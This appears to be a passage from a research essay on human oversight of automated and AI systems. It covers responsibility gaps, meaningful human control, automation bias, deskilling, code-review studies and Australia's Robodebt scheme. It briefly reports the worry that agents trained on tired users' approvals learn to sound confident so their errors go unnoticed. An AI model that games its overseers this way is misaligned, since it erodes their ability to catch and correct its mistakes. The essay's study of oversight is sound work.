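| | Is it accurate? | Is there time to check? | Are appeals quick? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
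| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on each condition and follow the results, they launch a system that all three oppose. Each can truthfully say she was against it, so we cannot explain the decision by what any one of them wanted. Pettit thinks a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options, and can act on that judgement. He warns that if we blamed only individuals, people would have an incentive to organise so that no individual was ever seriously at fault.

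Christian List, who developed the theory of group agency with Pettit, applied it to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals, and that either might in principle qualify as morally responsible. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability.

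Thompson doubts that much depends on whether an organisation is a moral agent. A court can fine the organisation either way, and its members still suffer the consequences and have to carry out the reforms. If a court fined the benefit agency, for example, the director might pay by cutting caseworkers. Thompson therefore objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible. Pettit also holds members responsible for their own part, so the two disagree less about practice than about whether an organisation is a moral agent.

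### Meaningful human control

A further group of philosophers wants to design systems so that gaps do not open in the first place. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by Article 36, a campaign group. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into two conditions:

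- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these conditions from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action if it results from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. Nobody approves each change of a traffic light, but a well-designed light responds to the traffic and to its engineers' concern for pedestrians, and an engineer who understands it can answer for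 its timing. A person in the loop, meanwhile, may lack control because they lack information or can influence only a minor part of the process.

The benefit agency fails on both conditions. It aims to support people with low incomes, but its software does not respond to incomes that vary from month to month. The developer's testers knew about this limitation, but the director who chose to use the software on seasonal workers did not understand it. This resembles Romanchuk and Bondar's responsibility vacuum, except that it concerns the whole system rather than a single approval.

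An advantage of the conditions is that an agency can examine them before launch. But Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition, and it is unclear how well a system must track people's reasons to pass. Tracing also becomes harder as systems become more sophisticated, because somebody still has to understand them. On this point the proposal comes close to the rival view, since a more capable system needs more knowledgeable people even if it does not need more approvals.

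### Overseeing the system instead of each decision

Ben Green proposes shifting the burden from individual overseers to institutions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they require people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do. He thinks these policies also do harm, because a nominal overseer reassures the public about a faulty algorithm and helps agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

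Green proposes two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. Then the public must have a chance to review the justification, and the agency cannot adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. Under this scheme, the benefit agency would have had to show that its caseworkers could spot a wrong income in four minutes. It could have tested this by giving them files with known mistakes.

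Institutional oversight can cope with a growing number of decisions in a way that individual review cannot. By the 3/n rule, an auditor who recalculates a random sample of 150 refusals will very probably find at least one error if 2% of all refusals rest on a wrong income. The same sample size works whether the agency issues 10,000 refusals or a million. However, the number of people who need a correction does grow, and at a million refusals it would be 20,000.

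It is harder to know what to sample when many AI agents work together, because a harm may arise from their interactions even though each agent's output looks reasonable. One agent might estimate incomes while another looks for fraud, for example, and each might treat the other's guess as confirmation. In an article in *AI & Society*, Jeremiah Bohr argues that tools for explaining single outputs to people do not suit this kind of system. He proposes "coordination transparency", which has four components:

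- logs of the interactions between agents
- live monitoring of how the agents coordinate
- hooks that let people intervene
- boundary conditions for what the agents may do

Bohr's proposal focuses on where such problems start, but someone still has to interpret the logs. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 100 agents can form 4,950, so most of the monitoring would probably have to be automatic. The people who build these systems also haven't settled what transparency should involve. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 early adopters of multi-agent systems for *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, which describes transparency in such systems as under-defined.

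Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, would spread oversight most widely. They want schools, professional training and adult education to teach people to recognise when an AI system needs scrutiny, so that society as a whole can provide oversight. They offer a theory but no data. The fruit picker knew her own income better than anyone at the agency, so claimants can clearly help to find errors. But noticing the error did not help her until someone with a duty to listen heard her appeal.

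### Three ways to answer for one refusal

These proposals lead to different results for the fruit picker's €3,000.

A tribunal could divide the blame, giving the agency 50%, the developer 20%, the auditor 20% and the caseworker 10%. If each pays only its own share, the claimant has to collect €1,500 from the agency, €600 each from the developer and the auditor, and €300 from the caseworker. If the developer has gone bankrupt, she is €600 short. The percentages are also partly guesswork, since more care by any one of the four might have prevented the refusal.

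If the tribunal holds all four fully liable, as a legal version of Floridi's default would, she can claim the whole sum from any of them who can pay, and they can divide the cost among themselves. This suits her best and gives everyone a reason to look for errors, but it also makes the caseworker as liable as the director who set the caseworker's workload.

The agency could instead have given each person a separate duty before the launch. The developer would have to make the software flag any income pattern it had not been tested on. The director would have to try the software on local applicants first. The caseworker would have to phone anyone whose latest month looked unusual, and would need enough time to do so. The auditor would have to recalculate a random sample of incomes. Each would be fully responsible for their own duty but not for the others', and the agency would compensate claimants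 for errors, whatever the cause.

| | What the claimant receives | What the caseworker answers for | If nobody was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing blame | Up to €3,000, in four parts | A tenth of the harm | She may get nothing |
| Holding all liable | €3,000 from any of the four | All of the harm | She still gets €3,000 |
| Layering duties | €3,000 from the agency | Whether she made the call | She still gets €3,000, and the agency reviews the duties |

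Layering seems the fairest of the three, but it relies on a promise to pay regardless of fault, which comes from strict liability. Without that promise, the fruit picker would have to prove which of the four had failed in their duty.

### When a shared duty becomes nobody's

Floridi recognises that "distributed" responsibility too often becomes "diffused", so that nobody treats a shared problem as their own job. He expects that holding everyone fully responsible will prevent this, because the more people have to answer for a harm, the more likely one of them is to urge caution.

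Game theory gives a reason to doubt this. In the "volunteer's dilemma", which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, each of n people suffers a loss b unless at least one of them acts, and acting costs c, which is less than b. If they cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, then in equilibrium:

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

Suppose the burden of checking an income figure is a quarter of the loss each person would suffer if an error got through. A person working alone always checks. The chance that nobody checks is 6% with two people, 16% with four, and 21% with ten. Holding everyone fully responsible does not solve the problem, because the formula already assumes that each person bears the whole loss.

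People behave somewhat like this in experiments. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that only they could hear it, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of acting, at least one would act about 84% of the time, so five potential helpers would provide about as much protection as one.

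Both results depend on people not coordinating, and supporters of shared responsibility can reply that organisations can assign roles before anything goes wrong. If everyone knows that checking incomes is the auditor's job, she knows that nobody else will do it for her. Thompson calls his version of this "prospective design responsibility". An organisation names particular people to watch over its structure and change it or recommend changes. If they fail, we know whom to blame, even if many hands caused the disaster. He notes the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands, although the new ones have more precise duties.

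Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, and admits that the two can conflict, because people often learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. One of his examples is the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to some very risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that sold the securities chose and paid the agencies, so a strict agency risked losing its customers. The US Senate backed a plan for an independent board to assign an agency to each new security. The banks would still have paid, but they couldn't have shopped around for a good rating. Such a board could improve ratings without having to check them, however many there were. Congress dropped the plan from the final law.

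Institutions can fall behind too. An agency may replace its software before a public review of the kind Green proposes has ended. Its reviewers can keep up more easily than the overloaded code reviewer because one review can cover a million decisions, but only if the approved system stays roughly the same. An agency could decide in advance which changes require a new review and which official must stop the software until that review is complete. That official would need enough time and expertise to examine each update, and the agency would have to provide more of both as updates became more frequent.

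## Whether people can still supervise a system as it gets better

An official with the power to stop faulty software still has to recognise when it is faulty. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this gets harder as machines improve, even if they make fewer mistakes, because people get less practice at the work the machines take over. Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but researchers now test the same idea on programmers and doctors who work with AI.

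### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to an operator, who watches the machine and takes over if it fails. Bainbridge's argument about what happens next has four steps:

1. The machine does the routine work, so the operator stops practising. A skilled operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching, a skilled operator may perform like a novice.
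2. Knowledge fades too. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.
3. The operator loses track of what the plant is doing now. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm has no such time.
4. The machine usually hands over because something unusual has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, but has less.

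The damage can take years to appear. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. A company that automates today may likewise see no decline in its oversight until its experienced staff retire.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. That conclusion seems too strong for work that is easier to check than to do. For example, someone who could not draw up a school's timetable can still see that it puts two classes in one room.

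The argument matters most when shutting the machine down would be costly or dangerous and the failure develops slowly enough for a person to step in.

### Why people stop looking

A skilled overseer still has to pay attention. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

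People also check less when a machine has worked well for a long time, which researchers call complacency. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes a related problem, automation bias, as over-reliance on an automated system, sometimes even when other information contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when someone follows the machine's bad advice.

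Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid responded far less reliably than those with only their instruments.

Professionals make these errors too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time. Relying on a machine that is usually right can be sensible when checking is difficult, but these pilots could easily have checked the information they needed.

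In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights. They found that pilots were likely to "remember" afterwards cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An organisation that asks its overseers whether they checked may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied how well people oversee an AI coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks. The agent wrote a function, and the participant could read, edit or run it on examples, or question the agent, before handing it in. The code also had to pass automatic checks, but the researchers warned that these covered only basic functionality.

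The researchers decided in advance what the agent would get wrong. Its code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. In one of these, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance other than the expected zero.

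Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows where they fell short.

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
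| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Nearly all participants did some extra checking, but much of it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. A company that recorded only whether its reviewers were active would have thought most of this oversight was good. Activity could even be a misleading measure, because participants spent more of their time not typing when they fixed a defect (62%) than when they missed one (43%). They may have spent that time reading and thinking.

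Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's view that overseers need to know the work itself.

People might do better or worse in a real job. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than users of a good commercial agent. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, and people may try harder when mistakes matter. The experiment also had no group working without the agent, so it cannot show whether using it made people worse at finding defects.

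### Whether skills fade

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI chat assistant. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about three-quarters of a standard deviation) and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

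How people used the assistant may also matter. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz and took 19.5 minutes on the tasks. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took 22 minutes. But participants chose their own approach, so the second group may simply have been more eager to learn.

A quiz taken right after a short task cannot show what happens over months. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study, finds differences between cohorts in how people practise that are consistent with AI help. Its tests do not establish that AI caused these differences, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for causal evidence.

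Losing an existing skill is different from failing to learn a new one. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, a camera inspection of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out suspicious growths in late 2021. The centres used the AI only on certain days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction.

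In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% of 648. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which was higher than the doctors' unaided rate in the same months but no higher than their rate before they started using the AI. If the AI did cause the decline in unaided detection, a hospital that compared only days with and without the AI would overestimate its benefit, because part of the apparent improvement would only offset that decline.

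The decline may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they cannot rule out that busier doctors hurried. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

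A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
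|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the AI, since it did not improve their results. The trial could also have missed a modest effect, because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

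Even a temporary loss of skill would matter for oversight. If a machine fails without warning, its overseer has to work unaided that day and has no time to regain it.

### Whether supervising degrades the supervisor

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use findings like these to argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say users tire of an agent's constant requests for approval and stop looking closely at what they approve. Over time, users also lose the skills they need to judge those requests. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the 2025 argument against fully autonomous agents.

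Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could make this worse. Developers often train AI on people's reactions to it. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will reward agents for sounding that way, and the agents' mistakes will become harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this is already happening.

They answer three opposing views:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes many steps that the user must follow and authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.
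- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but note that users rarely study explanations in detail and that explanations can be wrong. No interface can cure exhaustion or a lack of expertise.
- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI. Training on human preferences may not produce it, because people tend to prefer agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

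The reply about adaptation is the least convincing. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in their first three tasks, saw their results, and then fixed 51% in the next three. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised defects more often. Some of this improvement may have been ordinary practice, but we would expect the opposite if overseeing always made people worse at it.

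The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people may fail to build skills, or lose them, when a machine does the work for them, and that they pay less attention when nothing seems to be going wrong. Overseers who still do some of the work and find out what they missed might stay competent or even improve.

### Keeping an overseer alert

Some researchers have tried making people answer for their decisions. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported a benefit among people who saw themselves as accountable. But employers may not be able to create that feeling. When Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable they made pilots, performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis of the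 data. Careful people may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

Some pilots guard against complacency by deliberately distrusting the automation. One pilot told the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) that they treated it like "a student pilot". This keeps their attention on the machine, but it depends on each pilot's habits.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes that rely less on an individual's attitude. They draw on earlier research but give no figures for how well each change works with AI agents, and each has an obvious drawback.

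| Remedy | What happens | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent first judgement | The overseer records a view before seeing the AI's | It uses up time the AI was meant to save |
| Friction | The system asks what evidence would change the overseer's mind, or pauses before a risky step | Users may prefer systems without it |
| Rotation | People move between tasks, or between working with and without AI | The organisation needs enough people who can do each job |
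| Practice without AI | Overseers regularly do the underlying work themselves | Output falls during practice |
| Planted errors | Known mistakes test whether the overseer is still catching them | Overseers may stop trusting the system |

Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. So asking people for an independent first judgement probably suits a few important decisions better than every approval.

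Bainbridge suggested that operators stay in practice by taking manual control for a short period in each shift. The World Economic Forum article similarly recommends that institutions require practice without AI rather than rely on good intentions. Institutions may have to enforce this requirement, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the participants in the group without AI used it despite explicit instructions not to.

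Planting errors is appealing because a visible failure seems to make people more alert. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so the true difference could be much smaller. But if alertness does fade that quickly, an employer would have to plant errors in a large share of tasks to maintain it. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate for this purpose, because operators would no longer trust the computer.

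Planting a small number of errors could still help measure how well oversight is working. Suppose a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%, and finds 12 real errors in the same period. If the real errors are equally hard to spot, there were probably about 30, and the reviewer missed about 18. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

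### From one reviewer to a whole organisation

Most of these studies measure individuals doing one kind of task, but organisations can also watch for patterns across many people's work, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. In the Polish study, individual doctors had performed too few examinations for the researchers to measure each one's decline reliably, but the pooled results revealed a drop. A hospital that tracks unaided detection rates might therefore notice a problem that its doctors could not see in their own work.

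Adding reviewers helps most with errors that one reviewer would probably have caught, and can achieve little on harder ones even if the reviewers' misses are unrelated. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task. If three such reviewers worked independently, all three would miss a billing defect less than 2% of the time, but a defect in the hardest task about 78% of the time.

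None of the experiments with AI varied how good the AI was, so they cannot directly show what happens as it improves. A better experiment would randomly assign whole teams to work without AI, with AI, or with AI and regular unaided practice, for at least a year. Some of the teams with AI would get a system that often made mistakes, and others would get one that rarely did. Researchers would regularly test everyone's unaided skill and plant the same defects in every team's work. They would then remove the AI from some teams to see whether lost skills returned. Budzyń and colleagues call for a similar randomised trial in colonoscopy, in which the same doctors work both with and without AI.

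Such a trial would need about 820 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, even if every examination were independent. Results from the same doctor tend to be similar, so the trial would also need many more doctors than the 19 in Poland or the 13 in Norway.

The trial should also count the errors that reach patients or customers, because these can fall even while supervision gets worse. Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and its overseers catch 60% of them, so 40 get through. If a better version makes 10 mistakes and the overseers catch only 30% of them, 7 get through.

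## Whether thinner oversight leads to more failures

The gain from a more accurate system can disappear if the organisation also makes many more decisions, which is often why it automated in the first place. The number of errors that get through depends on three quantities:

missed errors = volume × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 decisions a month. It gets 5% of them wrong and its staff catch 80% of the errors, so 10 get through. The office then buys software that makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets only 1% wrong. Staff have less time for each decision and catch 40% of the errors, so 60 get through, even though the error rate is a fifth of what it was. Because volume has risen tenfold and the share of errors that staff miss has tripled, the error rate would have to fall thirtyfold, to about 0.17%, to keep the number of missed errors at 10.

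The chance that a decision is wrong and stays wrong has fallen from 1% to 0.6%, so each claimant is safer, but six times as many people now need a correction. Which figure matters more depends on what the extra decisions are. If the office now answers people who used to wait a year, most of them gain, but if it accuses people whom nobody would have accused before, every false accusation is a new harm.

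### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through this kind of growth. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they go in. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

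The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then its own labels attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The accountability elasticity, which is the growth in oversight divided by the growth in activity, was therefore about 0.24 (50% over 210%). Measuring oversight by the number of changes with human comments gives a slightly higher elasticity of about 0.32, because that number grew about 1.7-fold even though its share of the total fell. On either measure, human review increased but did not keep pace with the number of changes. The share of changes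 that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of such changes grew roughly ninefold.

Reviewers did not get faster at careful work. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Before output rose, the slowest tenth of commented changes took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

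If thinner review had let much more bad code through, we would expect a larger share of changes to reverse earlier ones. That share fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. It is probably the best evidence from the software industry that a firm can cut human review without immediate trouble.

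Reverts are a limited measure. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while changes per developer rose 1.8 times, so each change was less likely to be reverted, but there were more reverts overall. Reverts also capture only errors that somebody noticed. If a billing program ignores refunds, nobody may find out for months, especially now that fewer people read the code. Developers often fix a fault with another change instead of reverting the first one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than changes in general, and the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones. Reverts also provide little information about outages or how hard the code will be to maintain in three years.

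The revert rate may have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because people never caught many serious defects. If either is true, the company lost little by reducing human review. The company could test this by planting the same defects in changes that people review and in changes that only AI reviews.

Adding AI reviewers does not seem to relieve the remaining human reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use AI.

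### Review in open-source AI projects

One company with an unlimited budget for AI tools may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, 17% of changes carried traces of AI authorship. The true share may be higher, because many tools leave no trace.

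Where there was no sign of AI, the share of changes that a person reviewed stayed at about 80%. For AI-written changes, it was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues give more weight to projects with more contributors, so a few busy projects may account for it.

Human review fell most clearly among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%. This fits the worry that review gets thinnest where output grows most, but nobody checked whether AI wrote the code, and the decline in review is smaller among projects that were active throughout.

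Reviewers also commented less per line of code. By June 2026 the rate was 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-written changes and 46% for other changes. Reviewers may not have written fewer comments overall, since the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. But someone who spreads a similar effort over nearly three times as much code will probably miss more. Bodkin and colleagues measured attention, not failures, and they use the data to argue for a new kind of audit they propose.

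*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the company study, found the opposite trend. The share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the level for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues warn that their results can reverse with reasonable choices about what to count. For example, the developer who told the agent to write the code may also be the only person who reads it. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if that reading counts, and less if it doesn't.

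Human review has thinned at one company that pushed hard for output and in parts of open-source AI development, but not everywhere. None of these studies shows that thinner review caused a wave of failures. The best-documented case of that kind comes from a welfare office and involved much simpler software.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits according to what people earn each fortnight. For years it compared the income people declared with what their employers told the tax office. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, reported that the comparison found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Because the work was slow, officers investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer provide detailed pay records.

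The government wanted to pursue the rest. This was the largest in a package of measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Under the scheme, later called Robodebt, software sent the letters and recipients had to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply or could not fill the gaps, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

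An invented case shows how averaging a year's income can create a false debt. A shop assistant earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$19,500 for the whole year. The software spreads this out as A$750 a fortnight, so she appears to have been earning while she was unemployed. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight, so the software calculates that she was overpaid A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for A$3,900 that she doesn't owe.

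The department estimated that it would carry out 783,000 of these interventions in 2016–17, about 39 times as many as before. Not every intervention led to a debt. Although the full rollout began only in September 2016, the department sent automated debt notices to 126,571 people that year.

Critics at the time pointed out that in about 20% of cases the department contacted someone and then found no debt. Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, objected to calling this an error rate, because the share had been about the same when officers did the work by hand. But the same share affects far more people as the number of cases grows. At 20%, 4,000 people have to clear up a false suspicion when the department handles 20,000 cases a year, and about 157,000 do when it handles 783,000. The 20% figure also could not include false debts among people who never replied, because the software averaged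 their income when they didn't respond.

Many people were likely not to respond. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that only about 40% of people made contact during trials in 2015 (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). Some letters went to old addresses. The department had deliberately left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people online, and its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, although the debts went back as far as five years.

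Keeping a person in the loop would not necessarily have prevented these failures. Before the online system was ready, the department ran an interim version in which officers applied the new approach by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies, and they still raised debts from averaged income. Getting the actual pay records from the employer had protected recipients before, and the scheme dropped that step in both the manual and online versions.

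### How long the correction took

Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A proposal to ministers in February 2015 noted that new legislation would be needed. By March the proposal no longer included that warning, and the version that went to Cabinet stated falsely that the department would not change how it assessed income.

Many people complained from late 2016. In his April 2017 report, Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the planning, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. That year, some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman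 (2019) reported "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations. The Federal Court declared a debt of this kind unlawful in November 2019, more than three years after the full rollout and about five years after the lawyers' first warning.

The Senate inquiry report *Accountability and justice* estimated that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued some 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. It has since refunded money and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a class action.

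Individuals have faced milder consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two heads of department, had breached the public service code of conduct. The Royal Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them. The Inspector of the National Anti-Corruption Commission, its watchdog, then examined that decision. The *Inspector's Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission's decision not to investigate referrals* (2024) dealt mainly with how the head of the anti-corruption commission had acted after declaring a conflict of interest.

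The investigation finally began in April 2025, and the commission published its findings in March 2026. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two former officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either to prosecutors because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who approved the idea as minister and later became prime minister, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*.

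Robodebt is strong evidence that removing checks can multiply errors, because we know what the old check was and why it would have caught this error. It is weaker evidence about AI or automation in general, because the scheme rested on an unlawful rule and some officials concealed its problems. A more honest department might have stopped the scheme within months.

### Airlines with fewer people in the cockpit

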